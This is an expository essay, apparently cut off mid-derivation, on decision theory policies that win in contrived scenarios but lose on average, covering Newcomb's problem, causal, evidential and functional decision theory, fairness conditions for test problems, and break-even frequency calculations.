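# Policies that win in particular scenarios but do worse on average

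## What does it mean for a way of choosing to win?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and desires. One long-running argument in the field concerns policies that look foolish but win in some particular scenario. The stock example is "always jump off the nearest cliff". Following this policy would end badly almost anywhere, but it is easy to invent a world where a powerful being rewards exactly the people who jump, and there the jumpers do better than everyone else. Philosophers and forum writers have drawn opposite lessons from such cases. Some conclude that winning is a poor sign of having chosen rationally. Others answer that a win in one unusual scenario matters little beside losses everywhere else, and that we should look for a way of choosing that wins in general.

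People on both sides easily shift between discussing a single choice, a rule for choosing, a character trait and a whole theory of rationality. Keeping these four separate makes the argument much easier to follow.

### Acts, policies, dispositions and theories

An act is a choice on a single occasion, such as taking an umbrella to work this Tuesday. A policy is a rule that fixes an act for every situation the agent may meet, such as "take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10 percent, and otherwise leave it at home". Two people can perform the same act under different policies. If one carries an umbrella every day and the other carries one only when the forecast calls for it, someone who watched them on one wet Tuesday could not tell which policy each was following.

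A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way. Other people can often detect a disposition, and they treat its owner accordingly. Take a shopkeeper who would prosecute any shoplifter, however small the theft and however large the legal bill. She may never have to prosecute anyone, because the local thieves know about her and go elsewhere. Her disposition has then paid off without a single prosecution. The philosopher Richard Chappell separated the two ways of paying off in a blog post, *Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009). He called a disposition "desirable" if it has high expected value all things considered, including how others respond to it, and "rationality-enhancing" if it has high expected value through the actions it tends to produce. The shopkeeper's tendency is desirable in his sense, but it isn't rationality-enhancing if each prosecution would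 cost her more than it recovers. (The post also contained a mistake, which he corrected the next month in *Callous vs Caring Consequentialists* (2009): he had claimed that an act always inherits its rationality from the rationality-enhancing disposition behind it.)

A decision theory is more general than any of these. It specifies which act is rational for an agent with any given beliefs and wants, so it can generate a policy for each agent. It is normative, meaning that it concerns how people should choose, and the dispute about cliffs is normative too. The *Decision Theory FAQ* separates this from descriptive work, on how people do choose, and from prescriptive work, on how to help them choose better. For example, someone who keeps reading a dull novel only because she has already read 300 pages is committing the sunk cost fallacy. A descriptive theorist studies how often people do this,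 a normative theorist explains why it is a mistake, and a prescriptive theorist tries to train them out of it, apparently with some success when the training includes basic microeconomics.

Most normative theories score an act by its expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. To get an act's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, supposing that the agent performs the act, and adds up the results:

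EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, supposing the act) × U(outcome)

Suppose the bother of carrying an umbrella scores −1, getting soaked scores −10, and the chance of rain is 30 percent. Carrying the umbrella scores −1 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home scores 0.3 × −10 = −3 on average, so carrying it is better. The two scores are equal when the chance of rain is 10 percent, which is why the policy above uses that threshold. Over a month of days with a 30 percent chance of rain, someone who never carries an umbrella will do better than someone who always does on an average of seven days out of ten, but can still expect to do worse overall.

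*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a map of the known theories, describes expected utility as the predominant answer to the question of how to score a gamble once the possible outcomes are known. It separates this from the question of how a choice made before receiving some information should relate to choices made afterwards. The shopkeeper faces the second question. When she plans for the year in January, she may do best to settle on prosecuting every thief, but when she has caught one in June and has a lawyer's estimate, she may do best to let him go. She can calculate expected utility correctly both times and still reach these different answers.

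### Newcomb's problem

The debate about winning has mostly centered on one puzzle, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would take that box alone. The predictor has since left. *Functional Decision Theory* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which the predictor has been right 99 percent of the time.

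| | Opaque box full (predictor expected one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (predictor expected two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should take the act with the best expected effects. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because nothing she does now can change what is in them. If p is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

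Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should take the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If you learn that you are about to one-box, the million is very probably in place, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you learn that you are about to two-box, the million very probably isn't in place, so two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

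Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models that procedure. The predictor has a model of the agent's procedure. If the procedure yields "one box", a good model of it does too, and the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display expects the same on the other.

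In Newcomb's problem FDT and EDT lead to the same act and the same figures, so Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem to tell them apart. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent who follows EDT in its standard form won't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of CDT smokes, since abstaining can't remove a lesion. A follower of FDT also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her decision procedure and so her choice can't affect whether she has it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent who does best across both problems takes one box and smokes. CDT and EDT each lead to the better act in only one of them.

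They judge which agent is best by the utility we should expect it to attain, on average, if it faces the dilemma repeatedly. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time about everybody, one-boxers average $990,000 a round and two-boxers $11,000. Causal decision theorists accept this arithmetic and still take both boxes, so the dispute is over whether the gap is a reason to one-box.

### Where the cliff came from

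Yudkowsky had set out the attitude behind that paper nine years earlier, in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). He reported that the dominant view among decision theorists favoured two-boxing. On that view, the predictor (he called it Omega, and the name stuck) simply rewards people with irrational dispositions, and rational people are unlucky. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of the later paper, describes the general idea that it would be better to be irrational in some situations as "standard lore".

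Yudkowsky wrote that "Rational agents should WIN". By this he meant that an agent should get whatever it wants, which may include other people's happiness, so winning need not be greedy. He rejected the idea that an agent could lose reasonably. He proposed starting with the agents who leave with a lot of money, working out a theory of which agents tend to do so, and only then deciding what "reasonable" means.

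The sharper form of the maxim, which Yudkowsky made part of his definition of rationality, is that "you never end up envying someone else's mere choices". He took it from an exchange in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, by the philosopher James Joyce, between Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who leaves it and is rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse the money. Joyce holds that Rachel can say yes without conceding that she chose wrongly, because she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Yudkowsky thought this answer hopeless. He argued that Rachel could envy Irene's genes if Omega paid for genes, but Omega pays for taking one box, whatever the reasoning behind it. Rachel was free to do that, so she envies only Irene's choice.

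Yudkowsky once wrote that even Bayesian reasoning would have to go if, because of its decisions alone, it got "systematically lower rewards on some problem, relative to a superior alternative". Read strictly, this means that doing worse on one problem is enough to reject a way of choosing. But in a world that pays people who jump, a person who keeps away from the edge also gets systematically lower rewards because of her choice, so the strict reading would require her to change too. Yudkowsky may have meant "superior" overall, but he did not say so. Elsewhere he plainly wanted more than a single success. He set out to find a theory that one-boxes "without producing absurd results elsewhere", and he described the agent he wanted as one that generally receives high rewards on problems like Newcomb's. He gave no rule for weighing a success on one problem against a failure on another.

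In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, posted on LessWrong on 17 August 2010, Chappell argued against the maxim, disagreeing with both Yudkowsky and a recent post by Adam Bell, *Newcomb's Problem*. Bell used to ask which decision has the best payoff at the time, but had come to think he should ask which decision theory leads to the greatest payoff. Chappell noted that the philosopher David Gauthier had defended much the same position, and that Derek Parfit had built counterexamples to it. He argued against looking for the rich and copying them, because outsiders can reward irrational people for their dispositions without making their later actions more sensible. As an example, he imagined a demon who tortures only the reasonably rational. He also interpreted Rachel's wish differently. On his reading, she would like to have the one-boxer's disposition until the predictor fills the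 box, and then surprise everyone by taking both boxes, so she doesn't envy Irene's choice.

In the comments, one person argued that *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* was aimed at a kind of failure nobody needed to worry about. The theories the forum favoured at the time, which were forerunners of FDT, were meant for situations where outcomes depend on what an agent would do, not on why. Chappell's demon punishes people for how they think, regardless of what they do. Repeating a point from an earlier comment, the commenter conceded that there are "narrow circumstances where the decision theory 'always jump off the nearest cliff ...", but said that the policy "won't win on average" and that a theory built specially for such cases will also lose, and "quickly".

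Yudkowsky's essay had already used a cliff example to mock the complaint that one-boxers start with an unfair advantage. If the task is to decide whether to jump off a cliff, he wrote, we should be careful not to treat those who refrain as unfairly privileged by their refusal to jump. The commenter's version is harder for someone who advises looking at the money, because the jumpers still choose badly but in some situation are paid for it, whereas Yudkowsky's only suffer the consequences.

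### What the remark claims

The commenter called cliff-jumping a decision theory. By the definitions above it is a policy, and an unusual one, since it doesn't depend on what the agent believes or wants. The slip is harmless in conversation, but it hides a change of subject, from a policy that wins in one scenario and loses on average to what happens to theories designed around such a scenario. The commenter could be right about the policy and still be wrong about the theories.

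That the policy wins somewhere is an existence claim, and one worked example proves it. The commenter didn't supply one, so here is a candidate. A predictor secretly cures the dying child of every parent it expects to jump off the next cliff, and each of these parents values the child's life above her own. Parents with the cliff policy lose their lives and save their children. Parents with ordinary habits keep away from the edge and lose the children, which by their own lights is worse. (Winning means getting what one wants, so a dead winner is no contradiction.)

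Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can always construct a dilemma that rewards a bad decision theory. A participant in Chappell's thread wondered whether, for any theory, Omega could also study it and then set a problem on which its followers are bound to lose. If so, winning or losing in one scenario doesn't show whether a theory is good or bad.

Something similar happens in ordinary games that don't involve Omega. *Which decision theory should we use?*, a LessWrong thread from the same period, opens with the question of what "better" could mean for a decision theory, and recalls that no strategy is optimal in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The best reply to an opponent who always defects is to defect from the first round on. But if the opponent cooperates until the other player first defects and then never cooperates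 again, defecting in the first round of a long game loses all the gains from cooperation. No opening move is best against both opponents, so a player can at most look for a strategy that does well against the opponents she is likely to meet.

The claim "It won't win on average" therefore needs a different sort of evidence. A policy's average return is the sum of its payoffs in each scenario, weighted by how often the scenario occurs. Judging whether a policy wins on average requires a list of scenarios, a frequency for each, and a rival policy to compare. The commenter gave none of these. With real cliffs the omission hardly matters, because people meet plenty of cliffs and no secret benefactors. But the claim then depends on how rare benefactors are, which is a fact about the world. No one could tell from the policy's wording alone whether it wins or loses on average.

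Whether a policy wins on average also depends on what the average is taken over. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a policy in a single dilemma by the expected result of facing that same dilemma repeatedly. By that measure, the cliff policy wins on average in the parents' dilemma, because parents who follow it would get more of what they want each time than cautious parents would. The commenter must have meant an average over different scenarios. Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to this when they ask how an agent would do in Newcomb's problem followed by the smoking lesion, but that covers only two problems, each faced once.

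The commenter claimed that any theory "designed specifically for such scenarios" will lose. A single exception would refute this claim. Testing it means taking a theory built with an unusual scenario in mind, working out which acts it leads to in ordinary situations, and comparing the results with those of its rivals. The cliff policy fails this test because it requires the same jump at every cliff, but this doesn't show that a theory fails because its author was thinking about cliffs.

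The same test applies to the theories that the commenter was defending. A sceptic in the thread asked what evidence there was that anyone could improve on the standard solution to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma "without creating losses elsewhere". Seven years later, Yudkowsky and Soares gave an answer that addresses such losses. They argue that FDT leads to the same choices as CDT and EDT where events correlate with the agent's act only because the act causes them, so its followers lose nothing in those cases. That covers a large part of ordinary life, but it leaves out settings where agents act on predictions about one another, which are the settings for which Yudkowsky and Soares built the theory.

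The commenter's claim that a bad policy loses "quickly" needs separate support. A follower of the cliff policy loses quickly because the first ordinary cliff kills her, leaving her no later rounds in which to meet a benefactor. Few bad policies fail that fast. A man who never carries an umbrella can go a whole dry summer without finding out that his policy loses.

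## How can an irrational act or way of thinking be rewarded?

The benefactor in the parents' story cures the child of every parent it expects to jump, even one who then loses her nerve at the edge. Another benefactor might reward only parents who actually jump, or might reward parents for what they think on the way to the edge. These arrangements are easy to confuse because they can reward much the same people, but they differ in whether the reward gives anyone a reason to jump.

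### Three benefactors at the cliff

Suppose this time that each parent knows how her benefactor works. As before, she values her child's life above her own.

Suppose someone cures the sick child of any parent who jumps off a cliff. Because jumping causes the cure, followers of CDT, EDT and FDT would all jump. The choice is terrible, but jumping isn't irrational. A parent who had never heard of the offer and jumped on a whim would be acting irrationally, though her child would still be cured. So a reward for an act can reward irrationality only if the agent doesn't know about the reward or misjudges it. An agent who understands the reward can weigh it with the act's other effects, as she would weigh extra wages for dangerous work.

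A forecaster has already cured the child, or declined to, by the time the parent reaches the edge. A parent who follows causal decision theory doesn't jump, because jumping now can't cure the child. One who follows evidential decision theory and hasn't heard how the child is doing will jump if the forecaster is reliable enough, since jumping would be strong evidence that the child has been cured. One who follows functional decision theory jumps because the forecaster modelled her decision procedure. Whether the forecaster is rewarding an irrational act therefore depends on which theory of rationality is correct.

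Suppose a mind-scanner examines how each parent decides, and cures the child only if the parent uses the bare rule "there is a cliff, so jump". A parent who jumps to save her child fails the scan, because she was thinking about her child. Nothing she chooses at the cliff will help, since she would have had to be a different sort of thinker before the scan. If someone had offered her a pill that made her use the bare rule, causal decision theory (CDT) would have favoured taking it. But taking the pill is a separate act with a good reason behind it, and it doesn't make the rule any more sensible.

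| Parent | Paymaster | Forecaster | Mind-scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps at every cliff, by rule | Child cured | Child cured | Child cured |
| Jumps in order to save the child | Child cured | Child cured | Child dies |
| Seemed certain to jump for the child, but balks | Child dies | Child cured | Child dies |
| Keeps away, as everyone expected | Child dies | Child dies | Child dies |

Someone who pays for an act and someone who responds to a forecast of it treat a parent differently only when the forecast is wrong. A very reliable forecaster can therefore look like someone who pays for the act itself.

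The demon in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* also scans people's brains, and it tortures those who are reasonably rational. Chappell added a second example, in which a person is rewarded every time she honestly believes the conclusion of some fallacious reasoning. She can't earn the reward just by deciding to, because people can't choose what they honestly believe.

One commenter objected that people in such stories don't really want to be irrational. They want another player to believe that they are, and they must actually be irrational only because that player is effectively omniscient. This explains bluffing well, but it doesn't explain the demon example. If the demon had set a written test, a clever person would have failed it on purpose. That would have been rational, because her fate would have depended on her answers, which are acts. She can't fake the result of a brain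 scan, so she really would be better off less rational, and she can't change that by choosing well.

### Alphabetical decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares use a silly rule to show how an irrational decision theory can be rewarded. A follower of "alphabetical decision theory" picks the act whose description comes first in the alphabet, under some fixed way of writing descriptions. She would jump if her options were written as "jump" and "stay", but keep away if they were written as "leap" and "keep away". The rule does poorly in most dilemmas, but it does well if a reliable predictor rewards the people who follow it and punishes everyone else.

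Yudkowsky had used almost the same example in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, with the last option in place of the first. He imagined a being that rewards people who choose an option because it comes last alphabetically, and gives nothing to anyone who picks the same option for a different reason. The being therefore has to scan people's minds. If it rewarded the choice alone, anyone could collect the reward by working out which option came last and taking it.

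A causal decision theorist can argue that Newcomb's problem was likewise designed to favor EDT and FDT. On this view, the one-boxer's million doesn't support one-boxing, just as the alphabetical agent's prize doesn't support choosing alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares make two replies.

One argument starts with what we already know about each theory. Alphabetical decision theory gives bad answers almost everywhere, and EDT does badly in the smoking lesion problem, so "this problem rewards irrationality" may well explain an isolated success for either of them. Using the phrase on its own as an argument against a new theory begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is rational. This seems right, but it only removes an objection to the new theory. The theory would still have to be shown to do well on other problems.

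Their other reply is the one Yudkowsky had made to Joyce, that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards the choice and not the reasoning behind it. An agent who one-boxes by tossing a fair coin might cause trouble, but one who does it from superstition, or because her grandmother told her to, gets the million as long as the predictor can predict her choice. The being that favours the alphabet would not reward her, because she did not choose alphabetically.

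### A demon for every theory

Anyone can build a scenario that defeats a given theory, X. Suppose a demon inspects each visitor and pays $1,000,000 to everyone who doesn't follow X. It then offers every visitor tea or coffee, so that there is a decision to make. Followers of X leave with $1,000,000 less than everyone else, including people who choose by an arbitrary rule such as alphabetical order.

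We can imagine a demon that punishes the followers of any given decision theory, including CDT and FDT. The same would be true of the theory "do whatever would be wisest", if anyone could write it down. So a demon that punishes CDT agents gives us no reason to prefer FDT, since another demon could punish FDT agents in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and conclude that no decision theory outperforms all the others in every setting.

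### Restricting the test to fair problems

The usual response is that only fair problems should count when we compare theories. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They claim that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in all fair problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate. They report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. They consider Newcomb's problem fair, but would agree that the predictor treated an agent unfairly if it withheld the million because a brain scan showed that she used CDT.

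Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes a similar distinction. He compares testing a decision theory to testing a drug, but through thought experiments. The experimenter describes a situation in which the agent has accurate beliefs and unlimited thinking power, then works out how well people who use each theory do on average. The set-up is "theory-extensional" if the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the theory the agent uses. Otherwise it is "theory-intensional", and Greene sets it aside. If a demon kills followers of CDT, he argues, counting this against CDT would be like calling a flu treatment ineffective because a placebo beat it in a trial where someone poisoned all the patients who got the treatment.

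The two definitions differ slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the mind reader does this while the agent is choosing between tea and coffee. The payment doesn't refer to any theory, so the set-up is theory-extensional by Greene's wording. It isn't fair by the other definition, because the payment depends on what the agent would do in a different dilemma. The second definition is stricter and works better here. Under Greene's, a demon could identify followers of CDT by what they would do in Newcomb's problem and punish them while they choose a drink, and the set-up would still count as theory-extensional.

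Decision theories give advice about acts, which is a reason for restricting the test in this way that favours no particular theory. A follower of X in the demon's tea room gets no money whether she takes tea or coffee, so better advice about drinks would not have made her any richer. Without such a reason, the restriction could look like special pleading, since the defender of any theory would like to exclude the problems it fails.

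But a causal decision theorist can say much the same about Newcomb's problem, since no advice given after the predictor has left will put a million dollars in an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that denying that agents have a say in which procedure they implement is very different from denying that they have a say in which action they output. The causal decision theorist agrees that she has a say in her action, but denies that this gives her any say in a prediction made yesterday. She can therefore accept that Newcomb's problem is fair in the defined sense and still think that rational people do badly in it.

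### Does Newcomb's predictor reward irrationality?

Causal decision theorists have described the predictor in Newcomb's problem in terms that make it sound like Chappell's demon. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), Gibbard and Harper concluded that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". The philosopher David Lewis quoted them with approval in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers aren't rich because "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and suggested the word "pre-rewarded" to avoid implying that the irrationality causes the reward.

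Lewis then asked whether people on both sides could accept the moral that a good enough predictor can always arrange for irrational people to get rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. Somewhat to his regret, he concluded that a one-boxer may consistently deny it. To show this, he imagined that the predictor changes sides and announces that from now on it will leave the million if and only if it predicts the choice that is irrational according to EDT, whichever choice that is. If neither choice is irrational, it never leaves the million.

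Write P(M | one) for the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and P(M | both) for her probability if she takes both. By EDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × P(M | one), and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × P(M | both) + $1,000. So one-boxing is better when P(M | one) is greater than P(M | both) + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

- One-boxing is the irrational choice. Then the predictor leaves the million for people it expects to one-box, so P(M | one) is close to 1 and P(M | both) is close to 0. But those figures make one-boxing the rational choice.
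- Two-boxing is the irrational choice. Then P(M | one) is close to 0 and P(M | both) is close to 1, which makes two-boxing rational.
- The choices tie. Then the predictor never leaves the million, both probabilities are 0, and two-boxing is better by $1,000, so they don't tie.

If a predictor announces a large enough reward for a predicted choice, that choice becomes rational by the standards of evidential decision theory (EDT). An announced plan to reward a choice that is irrational by those standards therefore contradicts itself, and nobody could carry it out.

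Lewis considered the objection that the agent may be certain she will do the rational thing, which turns out to be two-boxing. She then gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so P(M | one) is undefined and the argument fails at the first possibility. He replied that someone who is still deliberating can't be certain what she will do.

Lewis called the result a standoff. A follower of CDT can believe that the predictor openly enriches irrational people, because under CDT a reward for a predicted act doesn't make the act any less irrational. A follower of EDT can't believe this unless the reward is a surprise. The argument seems to apply to FDT too when the predictor models the agent's decision procedure, since a large announced reward for a predicted act would lead a follower of FDT to perform it. By the standards of EDT or FDT, someone who wanted to reward irrationality openly would have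 to scan for it, as Chappell's demon does.

Greene thinks readers have sometimes misunderstood the remarks by Lewis and by Gibbard and Harper. He reads them as claiming that the predictor rewards a predicted one-box decision, which these writers consider irrational. He says the further claim that the predictor rewards people *for* irrationality is false, because the reward is conditional on a prediction of one-boxing.

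A small change to the problem shows that he is right about the condition. If the transparent box held a bill for $1,000 instead of the money, and anyone who took that box had to pay the bill, followers of CDT would take only the opaque box. Newcomb's predictor would foresee this, fill the opaque box and make them rich. A predictor that wanted to reward acts that are irrational by CDT's standards would fill it for anyone it expected to take the bill. The two predictors behave alike in the original problem only because CDT favours two-boxing there.

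It is less clear whether Greene is right about what Lewis meant. Lewis wrote that the predictor's "announced policy" had been to reward in advance what causal decision theory counts as irrational, which is the description Greene calls false. But in the next sentence, Lewis described the policy as leaving a million for people who were going to take only one box. Greene advises causal decision theorists to accept that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem, and to stop trying to make this sound less bad by talking about what the predictor favours.

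### Problems built around a simulated theory

The fairness condition excludes the demon in the tea room and the being that favours the alphabet. It works less well for problems in which nobody inspects the agent but the payoffs depend on what a simulated follower of some fixed theory does.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which someone has a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses, but Carl, who follows causal decision theory, and Eve, who follows evidential decision theory, might win.

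Here is a version for any theory X. A visitor must go through the left door or the right door. Earlier that day, a machine simulated a follower of X facing the same choice and recorded which door the follower took. That door pays $1,000 and the other pays $1,000,000. The visitor knows all this but hasn't seen the record. Assume for the moment that X always leads to the same choice in the same situation.

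1. The machine runs X. Suppose the simulated follower goes left.
2. The payments are now in place, with $1,000 behind the left door and $1,000,000 behind the right.
3. A real follower of X arrives. She faces the same choice with the same information and the same way of deciding, so she goes left and gets $1,000.
4. A visitor with a different theory works out that the simulated follower went left. She goes right and gets $1,000,000.

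If X leads her through the right door, the doors switch roles and the result is the same. Thinking harder doesn't help the follower of X, because any argument that sends her through the right door would have sent the simulated follower through it too.

The problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because the payoff depends only on what the visitor does in the dilemma at hand. Anyone who goes left gets $1,000 and anyone who goes right gets $1,000,000, whatever their theory or reasons. Even a follower of X who went right by accident would get the million. Read literally, Greene's condition doesn't exclude the problem either, because the rules mention X but not as the theory the visitor follows.

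Forum writers turned this argument into a theorem using provability logic, which describes what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. They counted a problem as fair if the system can prove that any two agents who act alike get the same outcome. For every decision theory expressible in their framework, there is a fair problem in which its followers get only the second-best outcome while a simple rival gets the best. They called such problems "evil". Yudkowsky and Soares had hoped that, if someone could formalise fairness, a general-purpose theory would match or beat all its rivals in fair dilemmas. No such theory exists under this natural formalisation. Greene had left the question open for his own class of problems, but he suspected that no theory was best for all of them.

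Yudkowsky and Soares say that the game with the copy is intuitively unfair to Fiona, and most people will probably agree. It is harder to find a condition that captures this intuition, because one strict enough to exclude the two doors would probably exclude ordinary traffic as well. Suppose we disallowed any problem whose payoffs depend on what some fixed procedure recommends. In a town where most drivers follow the same navigation app, the river road jams when the app recommends it, and a driver who ignores the app gets home sooner over the hill. Her journey time depends on both her route and the app's recommendation, so the condition would exclude her problem, though nobody would say that the town had rigged the roads against the app.

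A follower of X could also try to be unpredictable. If X required a coin toss that the machine couldn't reproduce, she would have an even chance of getting the million. The designer can counter this by using ten boxes, only one of which holds $1,000,000. The machine runs the simulated follower many times, estimates how likely she is to take each box, and puts the money in the least likely one. If several boxes tie, it uses the lowest-numbered one.

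The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 0.1, and a follower of X has at most a 10 percent chance of getting the money. She reaches that limit if she chooses all ten boxes with equal probability. But the machine then puts the money in box 1 because all ten tie, and any visitor who isn't a follower of X can work this out and take it. Followers of X average $100,000, while other visitors can get $1,000,000. With a hundred boxes, followers of X would average $10,000.

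The rivals have an advantage because the machine simulates someone else. If it simulated each visitor and put the money where that visitor was least likely to look, everyone would face the same 10 percent limit.

For such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares instead suggest comparing how each theory performs in the problem aimed at it. They would compare Fiona's result in "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's result in "act differently from Carl". In the two-door version, this produces a tie, because every theory that always leads to the same choice in the same situation gets $1,000 in its own game.

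It doesn't always produce a tie. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box depend on what a simulated follower of a fixed theory does. The box contains the million if she takes one box and is empty if she takes both.

| Simulated follower | Visitor who follows FDT | Visitor who follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Follows FDT, so takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Follows CDT, so takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

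In the top row, the visitor who follows FDT chooses as if her choice also fixed the simulated follower's, so she leaves the extra $1,000. The visitor who follows CDT takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than she does. FDT's follower therefore does worse than CDT's in a problem that is fair by the condition that equal acts get equal pay. But if we compare each theory's result in the problem aimed at it, FDT's followers get $1,000,000 and CDT's get $1,000. Which theory does better depends on the comparison we make, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. In some cases there may be no matching problem.

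Another result from provability logic helps to explain what the losing agent lacks. It concerns a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT. The agent searches for a proof that one of her acts leads to the best outcome. If she finds none, she tries the second-best outcome, and so on, and she performs the first act for which she finds a proof. If the machine with the two doors simulates this agent, she can't prove that going right pays a million dollars. If she could, she and the simulated agent would both go right, and the right door would pay $1,000, so she would have proved something false. The same holds for the left door.

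If she is also given a true axiom stating what each door pays, she proves that the right door pays a million and goes through it. The machine simulated the agent without this axiom, so the axiom stays true. More generally, for every provably fair problem, some finite set of true axioms lets this kind of agent do as well as any agent could. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that a strong enough axiom about the consistency of arithmetic can replace the special axioms written for each problem.

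The agent fails at the doors because of what she can't prove. The way she uses what she proves is sound, and with the right axiom she gets the million. But adding the axiom changes her decision procedure, and the designer can put the new procedure in the machine.

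## When do losses elsewhere outweigh a narrow win?

Someone can always invent a problem in which a given theory or policy loses, so a useful comparison must consider how often each scenario occurs and how much is at stake when it does. For now, we assume that we know the frequencies, although it is harder to say where they could come from.

### The break-even frequency

The average return has a simple formula:

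average return = Σ frequency(scenario) × payoff(policy, scenario)

Now compare an unusual policy with a sensible rival. In the favourable scenario, which makes up a fraction p of the total, the unusual policy does better than its rival by an amount G. Everywhere else it does worse by an amount L. The gap between the two average returns is

p × G − (1 − p) × L

and the unusual policy comes out ahead when this is positive, which means when

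p / (1 − p) > L / G

The left side is the number of favourable scenarios for each unfavourable one, and the right side is the number of wins needed to offset one loss. Solving for p gives the break-even frequency, L / (G + L).

*Decision Theory FAQ* describes how King Carl of Sweden and 8,000 troops attacked a Russian army about ten times as large in 1700, and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. According to the FAQ, the attack turned out to be the right decision but was still irrational, because the Swedes had no good reason to expect the blizzard. Suppose a policy of attacking at such odds succeeds in blizzards and fails in clear weather. If a victory gains as much as a defeat loses, the policy is better than not attacking only if more than half of the battles take place in blizzards. If a defeat loses three times as much as a victory gains, more than three quarters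 of them must.

Scenarios where both policies lead to the same act don't affect which policy does better. A follower of the cliff policy and a cautious person behave alike in a supermarket, so adding a million supermarkets to the list won't change which of them is ahead. So for the cliff policy, p is the share of cliffs where the policy wins, and it doesn't matter how rare cliffs are.

L is itself an average. A policy that loses $10 in nine out of ten unfavourable scenarios and $1,000 in the tenth has an average loss of $109, $100 of which comes from the tenth. Someone who checked only a few ordinary cases could easily miss most of that loss.

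### How many cliffs would have to pay?

Suppose a predictor hangs a net below a cliff for anyone it expects to jump, and pays the jumper enough to leave them $1,000,000 better off after allowing for the fright and bruises. Jumping off an ordinary cliff costs the equivalent of $10,000,000. A cautious person never jumps and gets nothing in either case. L / G is then 10, so always jumping does better on average only if there are more than ten cliffs with the predictor's net and payment for every ordinary cliff.

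If half of all cliffs had a benefactor, a jumper would lose an average of $4,500,000 per cliff. If one in a thousand did, she would lose an average of $9,989,000. With these stakes, the commenter's claim that the cliff policy "won't win on average" doesn't depend on exactly how common benefactors are. Someone who thinks they guard half of all cliffs and someone who thinks they guard one in a billion should both decide not to jump.

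But a large enough reward can make up for any rarity. If only one cliff in a million paid, the policy would still come out ahead if the reward were more than 999,999 times the cost of an ordinary fall, which is just under $10 trillion. Anyone who invents a scenario can choose whatever reward she likes. So we can never conclude from a scenario's rarity alone that a policy that wins there loses on average.

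Valuing a fatal fall at a loss of only $10,000,000 also favors the cliff policy. We can check this figure with the continuity axiom, a standard assumption behind expected utility. If an agent prefers $1,000,000 to nothing, and nothing to death, the axiom says there is some probability at which she would be indifferent between getting nothing for sure and a gamble that pays the million with that probability and otherwise kills her. Each jump is that gamble, so this probability is also how often there must be a net for her to break even by jumping. If she considers the fall ten times as bad as the prize is good, she would be indifferent when the chance of death is 1 in 11, and few people would take that risk for a million dollars. *Decision Theory FAQ* suggests that someone might be indifferent when the chance of winning is 99.9999 percent. For that person, a fall is 999,999 times as bad as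 the prize is good, so jumping would be the better policy only if there were more than 999,999 nets for every bare cliff.

### When the first ordinary fall is fatal

The calculation so far treats a fall as a bill, which the jumper pays before walking on to the next cliff. Suppose instead that an ordinary fall ends her life, and that each cliff she meets has a net with probability p, whatever happened at the others. She collects at least one reward with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on. The expected number of rewards before her first ordinary cliff is the sum of these probabilities:

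p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

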